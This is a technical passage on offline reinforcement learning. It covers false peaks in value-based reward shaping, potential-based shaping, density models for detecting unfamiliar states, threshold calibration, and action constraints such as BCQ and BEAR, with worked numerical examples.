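If V is correct along the route to the microwave, those bonuses add at most 1, because an average of values between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1. Opening the door is therefore worth at most 4.06, so the agent does better at the false peak. Even a false value of about 4.5 would be enough to make the false peak the better option.

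An agent that collects the false bonus first will not go on to open the door if the door is still 50 steps away. It would lose the 8 again by leaving the peak, and opening the door would bring back at most 4.06.

The formula needs the factor of five even when V is exactly right. One step before the door opens, V is 1. After the episode ends, no reward remains, so V should be 0. The reward for the last step would be 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 without the factor, the same as for standing still, but is 5 + 0 − 1 = 4 with it.

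### Discounting the bonus

Chang and colleagues based their bonus on Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, but the original formula contains the discount factor:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ can be any function of the state. With Φ = V, the two formulas are identical only at γ = 1. Otherwise the printed version adds (1 − γ)V(s′) at every step. At the false peak, with γ = 0.99, this term is 0.08 per step, and its discounted sum over endless steps is 8.

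With the discount factor included, the agent receives 0.99 × 8 = 7.92 on arriving at the peak and then loses 0.08 on every step it stays there. The discounted losses add up to 7.92, so they cancel the initial gain. More generally, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted bonuses of an endless run sum to −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, sets out the proof that the best policy survives. Start from the Bellman equation for the original task and subtract Φ(s) from both sides. The result is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus, and its solution is

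Q*(s,a) − Φ(s)

where Q* is the optimal Q-function of the original task. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action is still the best. This holds for any bounded Φ, including a V that is badly wrong. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the environment.

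Klassen illustrates the danger with a bicycle simulation from 1998. Its designers rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Under the kitchen formula, the agent does lose the bonus when it leaves, but it isn't penalized for staying.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a running humanoid robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee and so can change the best policy.

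The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how long the agent takes to find it. Wiewiora (2011) proved that using Ng and colleagues' bonus produces the same learning updates as omitting it and adding Φ to the initial Q-values. A false value of 8 therefore acts like an overly optimistic initial estimate. The agent goes to the state, finds no reward and gradually lowers its estimate, but a large false peak could still use up many of a limited number of training steps.

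Another option is to keep correcting the learned reward itself. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward from videos by estimating progress towards a goal, then refines it adversarially while the agent trains.

### Episodes that stop early

The cancellation also depends on how episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if an episode stops after N steps, the bonuses add up to

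γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first term depends on the agent's final state, so it can change the best policy. In his example, one final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

Suppose training stops each episode after 60 steps. An agent that waits at the false peak keeps a bonus of 8 × 0.99⁶⁰ = 4.38. Opening the door at step 50 is worth 3.06, or 3.66 if the network outputs 1 for the final state and that value is also counted. Waiting at the false peak again earns more, even with the correct formula. With 200-step episodes, the bonus falls to 1.07 and opening the door earns more.

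Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 at whichever state ends the episode, so the last step removes any bonus the agent still has. The same rule has to apply when a time limit ends the episode, since that can happen in any state. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another.

While these corrections change how the agent uses V, Chang and colleagues changed V itself outside the training data. This also helps when V guides behaviour in other ways, such as choosing among predicted next states.

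### Setting V to zero in unfamiliar positions

Their density model covers only the position of the arm's end. It is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a few overlapping bell-shaped clouds. With two clouds, the density at position x is

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + w₂N(x; μ₂, Σ₂)

Each N is a normal distribution with centre μ and spread Σ, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Fitting the model means choosing the centres, spreads and weights that make the demonstrated positions as likely as possible.

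When the agent reaches a state with "less than a 1% probability" under this model, the algorithm replaces V(s) with 0 in the bonus. If V is 0.6 at the arm's current position, moving to an unfamiliar position gives a bonus of −0.6, no matter how high the network's output is there, and remaining in unfamiliar positions gives a bonus of 0.

It is unclear what the 1% refers to. A continuous distribution gives every exact position a probability of zero, and its density depends on the units. Take a single cloud with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each of three directions:

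- If the rule is that the density must be at least 0.01 and positions are in metres, the arm can go about 42 centimetres from the centre.
- If positions are in centimetres, the same rule rejects every position, because the density is below 0.01 even at the centre.
- If the rule rejects the outermost 1% of the distribution, the limit is about 34 centimetres.

Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose one of these interpretations. Setting a threshold in general is even harder when the data don't form clear clusters.

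The density model also accepts many unfamiliar states, because it ignores most of the 24 numbers. If the arm knocks the kettle somewhere no demonstration put it, the state is new to V. But if the arm's end is still in a familiar position, the model accepts the state and the agent receives whatever bonus V produces.

Zero is a low value here only because the true values lie between 0 and 1. If the task instead gave a reward of −1 per step until the door opened, the true value at 50 steps from the goal would be about −39.5 with γ = 0.99. Replacing V with 0 outside the data would then make unfamiliar states look about 39.5 better than that state, which would encourage the agent to leave the familiar region. The replacement value therefore has to be low compared with the values inside the data.

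Even with rewards of 0 and 1, a value of zero outside the familiar region may not be low enough to keep the agent inside it. At γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps from the goal is worth 0.61, so the agent loses a lot of value by leaving. At γ = 0.9, the same state is worth less than 0.01, so the agent loses almost nothing.

### An output that cannot exceed 1

The other remedy needs no density model. Chang and colleagues changed the network's output to

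V(s) = 1 − ‖φ(s)‖

where φ(s) is a list of numbers that the network computes from the state, and ‖φ(s)‖ is the length of that list as a vector: the square root of the sum of squares. They call this the "1-norm" form, but the length is the ordinary Euclidean one. If φ(s) is (0.3, 0.4), its length is 0.5 and the value is 0.5. If φ(s) is (3, 4), the value is −4. The value reaches 1 only when every number in the list is 0.

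The value can never exceed 1, so a false value of 8 is impossible. Chang and colleagues also expected unfamiliar states to get low values, because the network would give them more or less random features, which would rarely be close to zero. Unlike the ceiling, this is not guaranteed, because it depends on how networks usually behave.

In the earlier example, the ceiling alone removes the problem. A false peak can now have a value of at most 1, so reaching one in ten steps is worth at most 0.99⁹ = 0.91. Opening the microwave is worth at least 3.06, so the agent does better by opening it.

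The same holds for any false peak, however near, because no peak can now yield more than 1. Counting only task reward, the factor of five means that a false peak ten steps away would outscore opening the door only if opening it took more than about 170 steps.

Capping V at 1 would give the same ceiling but wouldn't lower the values of unfamiliar states below the goal's. Chang and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the ceiling from that of low values in unfamiliar states.

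The ceiling also has to match the task. Chang and colleagues propose the form only for tasks with sparse rewards. The December 2021 workshop version of the paper had only the density model, and they added the form later.

### Results in the kitchen

Chang and colleagues compared V with no safeguard, V with the density model, and V in the 1 − ‖φ(s)‖ form. They ran each condition with five random seeds and plotted success during training with 95% confidence intervals. Every method solved the task poorly without a safeguard, but the agent could solve it consistently with either one.

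The methods included D3G, a competing way of learning values without recorded actions, and an agent trained on the sparse reward alone. The sparse-reward agent has no V to correct, so Chang and colleagues gave it a reward of −1 outside the density model's region and 0 inside. They meant this to give it the same help in staying near the demonstrations, but the penalties differ in size because an agent using V loses its current value once, when it leaves the region, while the sparse-reward agent receives −1 on every step outside.

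The density model could have helped for a reason unrelated to false values. It discourages the arm from leaving the region where people had moved it, which leaves less space to search for the handle. This is less likely to explain the whole improvement, because the 1 − ‖φ(s)‖ form also worked and sets no boundary on the arm's position. That form may still discourage exploration, though, if unfamiliar states have low values.

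The published learning curves show that the unprotected agent failed and that both safeguards helped, but not that the agent was at a false peak in V. A record of where it went and what V was there would be more direct evidence. The curves also give no reason to prefer one safeguard over the other, since both solved the task and Chang and colleagues compared them on no other task.

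## Fitting a density model and choosing its threshold

In the kitchen experiment, the density model left out most of the state, and it was unclear what its 1% threshold meant. Anyone building a similar safeguard has to decide which variables to model, which type of model to fit and where to set the threshold.

### What to model

A model of states, p(s), estimates how familiar a situation is but contains no information about actions. A model of actions given states, p(a|s), estimates how likely the behaviour policy was to take an action in a state. Unseen actions corrupt Q-learning's targets, so p(a|s) is the natural choice for protecting training. p(s) is more useful for a value function V(s) that guides an agent after training.

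A network that models p(a|s) will output a distribution of actions for any state, even one unlike anything in the dataset. Its scores there are as unreliable as the critic's. A joint model avoids this problem, because

p(s,a) = p(s) p(a|s)

Suppose 10% of the recorded steps in the grid start in the top left square, and half of those go right. The joint probability of that square and that move is 0.05. Only 0.01% of the steps start in another square, and all of those go right. The conditional probability of moving right from that square is 1, but the joint probability is 0.0001. The joint model correctly shows that the dataset has little information about the second square. But it gives a low score to every action there, which doesn't help an agent already in that square choose one.

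For a method that trains on simulated transitions, *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models the joint density of the action and the next state, p(s′,a). The transition probability p(s′|s,a) would not serve the same purpose, because it describes where an action leads, not how often that action appears in the dataset. But p(s′,a) leaves out the current state, so it can't distinguish a familiar transition from an unfamiliar one with the same action and next state.

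The scores also depend on how we represent the inputs. If a quantity x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere. If we record y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y), which is 5 at y = 0.01 and 0.5 at y = 1. The events are the same, but some now look ten times as likely as others. Rescaling every variable to a similar range is a sensible start. For camera images, modeling a short list of features from a trained network is often better than modeling the raw pixels, but the density model can't detect anything that the features leave out.

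### Types of density model

A Gaussian mixture models the data as a weighted sum of Gaussians. It takes little compute, and its formula gives the exact likelihood, which is the density under the fitted model. The model can still fit the data badly, for example when it has too few Gaussians. If drivers pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a single Gaussian peaks in the middle, at the obstacle. Two Gaussians solve this problem, but a complex dataset may need many more.

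Kernel density estimation puts a small bell curve on every recorded point and averages them:

p(x) = (1/N) Σ K_h(x − xᵢ)

K_h is the bell curve and h is its width. If h is too small, almost every new input looks unfamiliar, and if it is too large, real gaps in the data look familiar. The model requires no training, but each query requires a search through the stored data. Tumay and colleagues shortened this step by using only the 100 nearest points.

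A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each input x into a short code z and then reconstructs the input from it. The exact likelihood would require a sum over all possible codes, so the VAE gives a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the reconstruction is accurate. The second subtracts a penalty for codes that are unusual under a fixed reference distribution p(z). The gap between the bound and the true likelihood can vary between inputs, so the bound may rank two inputs in the wrong order. VAEs also tend to blur separate groups of actions together, which is one reason *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a normalising flow instead.

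A normalising flow is an invertible network f that turns the data into a standard Gaussian. Its likelihood is exact:

log p(x) = log N(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

N is the Gaussian density, and the second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. Each layer of the network must be invertible and have a Jacobian determinant that is easy to compute, which restricts the network's design. A neural ODE is a continuous version that replaces the layers with a differential equation, so each query requires numerical integration. Zhang and colleagues trained their flow partly by maximum likelihood and partly against a second network trained to distinguish the flow's samples from real data.

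An energy-based model outputs a single number E(x), which is low for familiar inputs:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the total probability 1, and computing it would require integrating over all possible inputs. We can set a threshold on p(s) or p(s,a) without knowing Z, because Z shifts every log-density by the same amount. But in a model of p(a|s), Z depends on the state, so we can't compare the energies of actions in different states.

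The usual likelihood estimate from a diffusion model is a lower bound that adds up terms for about 1,000 noise levels. Tumay and colleagues used only 20 to 50 of these to save time. The error of a single denoising step can also serve as a score, and it takes less compute.

| Model | Score | Exact likelihood? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Log-density | Yes | Choosing the number of clouds |
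| Kernel density estimate | Log-density | Yes, if the sum covers all points | Searching the dataset at every query |
| VAE | Lower bound or reconstruction error | No | One or more passes through the network |
| Normalising flow | Log-density | Yes | Restricted network design |
| Neural ODE | Log-density | Yes, up to numerical error | Solving an equation at every query |
| Energy-based model | Energy | No, unless Z is known | Training without Z |
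| Diffusion model | Lower bound or denoising error | No | Up to about 1,000 passes for the bound, one for the error |

The choice of density model need not depend on running time. When Tumay and colleagues trained policies on a half-cheetah dataset, the average time ranged from 380 minutes with the diffusion model to 614 with the flow model, and the flow model's runs varied by about 170 minutes.

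### Turning scores into a threshold

A density is an amount of probability per unit of length, area or volume. It can exceed 1, and it must be integrated over a region to give a probability. A fixed cut-off on the density is therefore ambiguous.

A percentile avoids this ambiguity. The procedure is:

1. Set aside part of the dataset, and fit the density model to the rest.
2. Score the held-out states and sort the scores.
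3. Choose the score that 1% of the held-out states fall below.
4. Treat any new state with a lower score as unfamiliar.

If the threshold is the 1st percentile of the model's scores on familiar states, about 1% of familiar states will cause a false alarm, whatever the score's units. The same procedure works for energies, reconstruction errors and lower bounds on likelihood, because it uses only the order of the scores. If a high score means that an input is unfamiliar, the threshold is the 99th percentile instead.

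We can check the rule by hand for a two-dimensional Gaussian. The Mahalanobis distance d measures how far a point is from the centre in standard deviations, allowing for correlations:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the centre and Σ is the covariance matrix. In two dimensions, the probability that a sample lies further out than d is exp(−d²/2). Setting this to 0.01 gives

d = √(2 ln 100) = 3.03

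If the standard deviations are 10 centimetres in one direction and 2 in the other, the boundary is an ellipse that extends about 30 centimetres one way and 6 the other. The density on this boundary is 0.8 if we measure in metres and 0.00008 if we measure in centimetres, although the ellipse is the same.

The held-out states should come from whole episodes that the model has not seen. Consecutive states in an episode are nearly identical, so if we hold out states at random, the model will have trained on their neighbours and the scores will be too high. The sample also has to be large enough to set the threshold accurately. With 1,000 independent states, the 1% threshold depends on the ten lowest scores, and the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 0.4% and 1.6%.

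A 1% false-alarm rate per step can still produce frequent false alarms across episodes. If the false alarms were independent, an episode of 200 familiar steps would have an 87% chance of at least one. This matters little if an alarm only adds a small penalty during training, but a lot if it stops the robot.

*LRT-Diffusion* (Sun and Cheng, 2025) also lets the user choose an error level, here for a likelihood-ratio test that runs while a diffusion policy generates actions. But a percentile of the scores for familiar inputs can't be used to predict how many unfamiliar inputs will pass the threshold, because that depends on how unusual they are and whether the model gives them low scores.

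### Where the samples lie in high dimensions

The densest region of a distribution can be one where samples almost never occur. A standard Gaussian is densest at its centre. In 100 dimensions, a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 100 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1. The sum is about 100, so samples lie about 10 units from the centre, give or take 0.7. The chance that a sample lies within 5 units is less than 1 in 10 trillion.

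Yet the density at the centre is e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times the density at a distance of 10. Samples are still rare near the centre because that region is so small compared with the shell around it. The 1% rule puts the boundary at a distance of 11.7, so it accepts every point inside, including the centre.

One remedy is to reject unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. If we reject 0.5% at each end, the accepted states lie between 8.2 and 11.8 units from the centre. Statisticians call the region containing nearly all the samples the typical set.

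The effect is weaker for most simulated robots. A next state and action together have 14 dimensions for the hopper and 23 for the half-cheetah. In a 23-dimensional standard Gaussian, samples lie only about 4.7 units from the centre, and correlations between joints reduce the effective number of dimensions. A state near the centre also has recorded states on all sides, so the critic may be more accurate there than at the same distance outside the data.

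### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found a more surprising failure in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. On average, the model assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to new CIFAR-10 images. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood, the house numbers averaged 2.39 and the new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the average difference was about 3,300 bits per image, which corresponds to a density ratio of 2³³⁰⁰.

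The same thing happened with a flow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with VAEs and a model that predicts images pixel by pixel. It happened throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. The house numbers may lie outside the typical set, in a region where the density is high but samples from CIFAR-10 almost never fall. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes two competing views, that the models estimate the density badly and that low-level features common to many datasets dominate the likelihood. Other work has found that simple images tend to get high likelihoods whatever they show. Le Lan and Dinh showed in 2021 that even a perfect model can fail, because densities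 depend on how the data is represented, as in the example with x and x².

The proposed fixes follow from these explanations:

- A likelihood ratio compares the model with a second one that captures only the background. The score is log p(x) − log p_background(x), so features common to both models largely cancel.
- A complexity correction uses the size of the image after compression, for example as a PNG file, to allow for the high likelihoods of simple images.
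- A typicality test rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies it to groups of images. It failed for a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, because CIFAR images had likelihoods that were even closer to the expected value than those of new faces.
- An ensemble correction lowers the score where several separately trained models disagree about the likelihood, at the cost of training all of them.

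*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that such methods reduce the model's information to one or a few numbers. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) instead uses outside information from a pretrained network that judges whether images have similar content.

Probably little of this applies to a robot described by joint angles, judging by *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026). Kim, Phee and Yoon tested a simple flow on 47 datasets of ordinary numerical records, most with fewer than 100 variables. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input is scored as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Glow scores only 0.064 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the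 unfamiliar data.

The flow averaged 0.858 on the numerical datasets, while the best of the 13 alternatives averaged 0.836. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images to fewer variables and weaker correlations between them. However, they defined failure leniently. A dataset counted as a failure only if most of the other methods beat the flow by a clear margin, so one where nearly every method failed didn't count. They also chose each method's settings to maximise its average score on these same datasets.

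The flow scored 0.95 on features extracted from CIFAR-10 images, but 0.58 on features from images of house numbers and 0.50 on features from the text of film reviews. Using features instead of pixels is therefore worth trying, but the detector still needs testing on the kind of unfamiliar input the agent is likely to meet.

### Density models in simulated training

Does a better detector produce a better policy? Tumay and colleagues tested this by putting five types of density model into the same method, GORMPO. It trains a policy on short simulated rollouts and lowers the simulated reward wherever the next state and action have a low density:

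r̃ = r − λ tanh(max(τ − log p(s′,a), 0))

The threshold τ is the 1st percentile of the log-densities on validation data. Log-densities above τ receive no penalty. Below τ, the penalty rises quickly toward its maximum of λ, reaching 0.46λ when the log-density is 0.5 below the threshold and 0.995λ when it is 3 below. The maximum matters because the models' scores have very different scales. On the medical data described below, the average negative log-likelihood was 4.3 for the kernel estimate and about 30,000 for the diffusion model.

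In the medical task, the policy sets the level of a mechanical pump for patients whose hearts can't pump enough blood, and should lower it when the patient is stable. The dataset has 17,865 samples from 379 patients, but few from unstable patients with little pump support. To test the detectors, Tumay and colleagues added shifted noise to recorded samples. The neural ODE was the best at distinguishing these from the originals. Of the five versions of GORMPO, the version that used the neural ODE also had the highest reward for patient stability and the fewest abrupt changes in pump level.

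The VAE and the diffusion model gave no penalty during policy training on this task, so they offered no protection. GORMPO with a flow got the best score for lowering support at appropriate times, but a competing method kept patients more stable. All these results come from six-hour runs in a learned simulator of patients, which may be inaccurate in the rare situations that the density model is meant to detect.

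For the robot tasks, Tumay and colleagues removed 22% to 27.5% of the data from D4RL's medium-expert datasets, all from one region of actions and rewards. They added their penalty to MOBILE, the model-based method that already penalises uncertainty. The table shows average normalised scores and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Dataset | MOBILE alone | With VAE | With flow | With diffusion | With neural ODE |
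|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 104.0 ± 1.6 | 106.0 ± 0.5 | 104.6 ± 1.2 | 103.0 ± 1.4 | 104.8 ± 0.4 |
| Hopper | 95.2 ± 24.5 | 113.0 ± 0.5 | 95.5 ± 29.8 | 113.0 ± 0.6 | 112.9 ± 0.6 |
| Walker | 116.0 ± 2.4 | 117.0 ± 4.3 | 118.0 ± 2.7 | 117.0 ± 4.5 | 49.2 ± 40.7 |

Most of the differences are small. The large difference on the hopper could come from one bad run out of three, given the standard deviations. On the walker, the neural ODE's penalty made the policy much worse. Tumay and colleagues also tried a base method with no uncertainty penalty. With that method, the VAE raised the half-cheetah score from 63.7 to 89.9, but no density model raised the hopper or walker score above 15.

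Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detection generally leads to better policies, except where the dynamics are very uncertain. Their exception is the hopper, where the flow was the best detector but barely changed the score, while the diffusion model was a poor detector but did well. They suggest that the diffusion model's very low likelihoods kept the penalty close to its maximum. If so, the penalty mostly subtracted a constant from the simulated rewards, and the diffusion model's success is not evidence for density estimation.

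The same experiments show that a model can rank samples well and still classify them poorly if its threshold is bad. The kernel estimate had a high AUROC on the robot data, but its accuracy at the chosen threshold was close to chance. The neural ODE accepted only about half of the familiar samples, although a 1st-percentile threshold should accept 99%. The test samples came from only five episodes, which may explain part of the gap. Engineers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on a second set of held-out episodes before relying on a threshold.

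GORMPO also comes with a bound on the policy's true return. An error of ε in the log-density loosens this bound by λε/(1 − γ), or 100λε at γ = 0.99. The proof assumes that the error is at most ε everywhere, including where there are no data. Tumay and colleagues say they can't verify this because nobody knows the true density.

### Detecting unfamiliar actions by denoising

*Beyond Penalization* presents DOSER, which uses denoising error instead of likelihoods. DOSER adds random noise to an action, uses a diffusion model to remove it in one step, and measures how far the result is from the original action. A second diffusion model does the same for states.

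A one-dimensional example shows why the error is larger for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the recorded actions follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the added noise has the same standard deviation. The best possible denoiser then halves its input, because noise accounts for half of the input's variance. For an action of 0, the average error is 0.4, all of it due to noise. For an action of 4, the error is about 2, because the denoiser pulls unfamiliar actions towards the recorded ones and outputs about 2.

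The study tested detection on 5,000 recorded state-action pairs and an unfamiliar copy of each, made by adding noise to the action. It set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on familiar pairs.

| Scale of the added noise | Unfamiliar actions detected | Familiar actions flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.2% | 0.9% | 0.964 |
| 1 | 96.6% | 0.9% | 0.998 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.9% | 1.000 |

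The false-alarm rate is as intended in every row, but at the smallest noise scale the detector misses 42% of the altered actions. The smallest scale is also the most relevant, because actions in D4RL's locomotion tasks range from −1 to 1, and noise with a scale of 5 mostly produces actions the robot could never take.

DOSER lowers its threshold from the 99th percentile to the 80th for the half-cheetah and hopper datasets that contain expert runs, and to the 60th for one pen-twirling dataset. At the 80th percentile, the detector classifies a fifth of the training data as unfamiliar. The study found that narrow datasets need a lower, stricter threshold than varied ones. DOSER therefore uses the percentile to tune how cautious the policy is, rather than to set an acceptable rate of false alarms.

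An unfamiliar action can still be good, so DOSER predicts the state it would lead to. If that state is familiar and has at least as high a value as the one reached by the best familiar action, training raises the action's Q-value. Otherwise, training pushes the Q-value towards the lowest possible return. This works only if the predictions are accurate. On one half-cheetah dataset, a poorly trained prediction model gave worse results than penalising all unfamiliar actions equally.

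DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine locomotion datasets. When it penalised all unfamiliar actions instead of distinguishing good ones from bad, it averaged 91.6. This is close to the 91.4 published for SVR, an earlier method that also penalises all unfamiliar actions but uses a VAE to find them. The study reports that denoising beat a VAE on every dataset when both used the same training method, so the detector probably helps, but the comparison with SVR suggests that the benefit is small on these tasks.

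Denoising errors may have some of the same weaknesses as likelihoods, although the study argues that they are more reliable. On a mixture of four Gaussians, where the true likelihood is known, the denoising error had a correlation of 0.97 with the negative log-likelihood. The error is smallest at the centre of the distribution in the one-dimensional example, and also in 100 dimensions, where samples almost never occur at the centre.

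### Detecting unfamiliar transitions

A density model of states would not detect a change in the environment if the states still look familiar. For example, if a robot picks up a heavy load, its joints may pass through the usual angles but respond differently to each command. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores transitions. It trains five VAEs to reconstruct the next state given the current one, using transitions that the finished policy produces in the training environment. A large reconstruction error suggests either an unfamiliar state or a change in the environment.

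The detector was tested on four simulated tasks with 2,000 episodes each. Half of the episodes were unchanged, a quarter had random disturbances to the actions, and a quarter had altered physics, such as different gravity. The detector's overall AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. On every task, it was 0.01 to 0.08 higher than the best competing detector's.

Prashant and colleagues also state a guarantee based on conformal prediction, which sets thresholds by ranking new scores among known ones. The usual version limits false alarms. If we flag errors above the 95th percentile of the known errors, we will flag about 5% of new familiar transitions, as long as they come from the same distribution as the known ones.

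The guarantee from Prashant and colleagues is instead that the detector should catch a fraction 1 − δ of unfamiliar transitions. To achieve this, the published algorithm sets the threshold near the bottom of the range of errors on familiar transitions. At δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile, so a single VAE would also flag 95% of familiar transitions. The detector reduces false alarms by raising an alarm only if the errors of all five VAEs exceed the threshold. But even if their errors were independent, all five would exceed it on 0.95⁵, or 77%, of familiar transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate.

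The guarantee also depends on an assumption about unfamiliar transitions, because the algorithm sets its threshold without any examples of them. For a single VAE, the detection rate is at least 1 − δ if unfamiliar transitions have errors at least as large as familiar ones. The failures with images show that this kind of assumption can be wrong. Requiring high errors from all five VAEs weakens the guarantee further, since one low error prevents an alarm. The AUROC results don't test the guarantee, because AUROC measures the ranking of scores without using a threshold.

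An engineer with only a fixed dataset would have to calibrate the detector on recorded transitions, which come from the behaviour policy rather than the new one. The detector can also score a transition only after observing it, so it can stop a robot after something unusual has happened but can't screen an action in advance.

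## Applying the density estimate to values, policies and rewards

A density score protects an agent only if it changes what the agent learns or does. The kitchen agent used its score in the simplest way, by replacing V with 0 in unfamiliar positions. Most methods use the data distribution earlier, during training, to limit which actions the policy can choose, lower the critic's values, or train the policy to return to familiar states.

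### Choosing among likely actions

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) introduced the idea of keeping the policy to actions like the recorded ones, and named extrapolation error, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained two agents on the simulated hopper with the same actor-critic algorithm and the same growing dataset. The first agent chose the actions that produced the data, while the second only learned from the data. The second agent performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. When the dataset came from an expert instead, the agent learning from it soon abandoned the expert's actions for others that its critic overrated.

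Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), chooses an action as follows:

1. A generative model, trained on the recorded actions, proposes a set of actions for the current state.
2. Another network shifts each proposal within a small range, towards a higher Q-value.
3. The agent takes the shifted proposal with the highest Q-value.

The algorithm chooses actions the same way at s′ when it computes a Bellman target, so it never maximises over the full range of actions. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a finite, deterministic environment with a table of values, this form of Q-learning does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The guarantee doesn't apply to neural networks. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the existing offline methods failed to outperform the behaviour policy when a single policy had produced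 the data.

BEAR, introduced in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), trains an ordinary policy network and limits its distance from the recorded actions. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples by their average similarity:

MMD² = E[k(a, a₁)] − 2E[k(a, b)] + E[k(b, b₁)]

Here a and a₁ are actions from the policy, b and b₁ are recorded actions, and k is a function that is large when two actions are close together. BEAR is meant to keep the policy's actions in regions that contain recorded actions, without making the policy match how often each one occurs. MMD has been observed to behave roughly this way with small samples, but this is not a general property of MMD, so the constraint may not work as intended on a new task.

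### What different constraints allow

BCQ and BEAR both aim for what Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call a support constraint. They distinguish four types, and all except the sample constraint have a limit ε:

- A density constraint keeps the whole policy close to the behaviour policy: D(π, π_β) ≤ ε, where D is a divergence such as KL.
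- A support constraint allows any action that the behaviour policy was likely enough to take: π_β(a|s) > ε.
- A sample constraint allows only actions recorded in that state.
- A neighbourhood constraint allows any action within a distance ε of a recorded one.

Suppose an action is a single number between −1 and 1, and the dataset has ten actions for some state. Nine are spread around −0.5, including one at exactly −0.5, and the tenth is 0.5. The behaviour policy that produced them is a mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 0.1, one centred on −0.5 with weight 0.9 and one on 0.5 with weight 0.1. The agent has three candidate actions. The critic's value estimates are accurate for two of them and far too high for the other.

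| Action | Density | Critic's estimate | True value | Sample constraint | Neighbourhood, radius 0.1 | Support, threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Rejected | Allowed | Allowed |
| 0 | 0.000015 | 3 | 0.1 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

With no constraint, the agent picks action 0 and gets 0.1. With either the support or the neighbourhood constraint, it picks action 0.55, the best of the three. The sample constraint rejects 0.55 but would allow the nearby recorded action, 0.5.

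The density constraint limits how far the policy as a whole can move from π_β, rather than accepting or rejecting single actions. If KL(π‖π_β) can be at most 0.1, the agent can raise the share of actions near 0.5 from 10% to about 26%. If those actions are worth about 0.9 each and the actions in the other cluster about 0.4, the policy's average value is 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.4 = 0.53, compared with 0.9 under the support constraint. Even with correct value estimates, the policy still takes the worse actions about 74% of the time, because it has to stay close to the data, where they make up 90% of actions.

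Mao and colleagues make this point with a bound. If the KL divergence is at most 2ε, the policy's return exceeds the behaviour policy's by no more than

2 r_max √ε / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, this is 20,000√ε. Since no return can exceed 100, the bound is informative only if the KL divergence is below about 0.00005. For realistic limits on the divergence, it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

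The support constraint looks best in the table, but the table uses the true density. A single Gaussian fitted to the same behaviour has a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.32, which gives a density of 0.57 at 0 and 0.014 at 0.55. With the same threshold of 0.1, the constraint now allows the overrated action and rejects the best one. The neighbourhood constraint can't fail this way, because it doesn't use a density model.

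### Penalising low density in the policy

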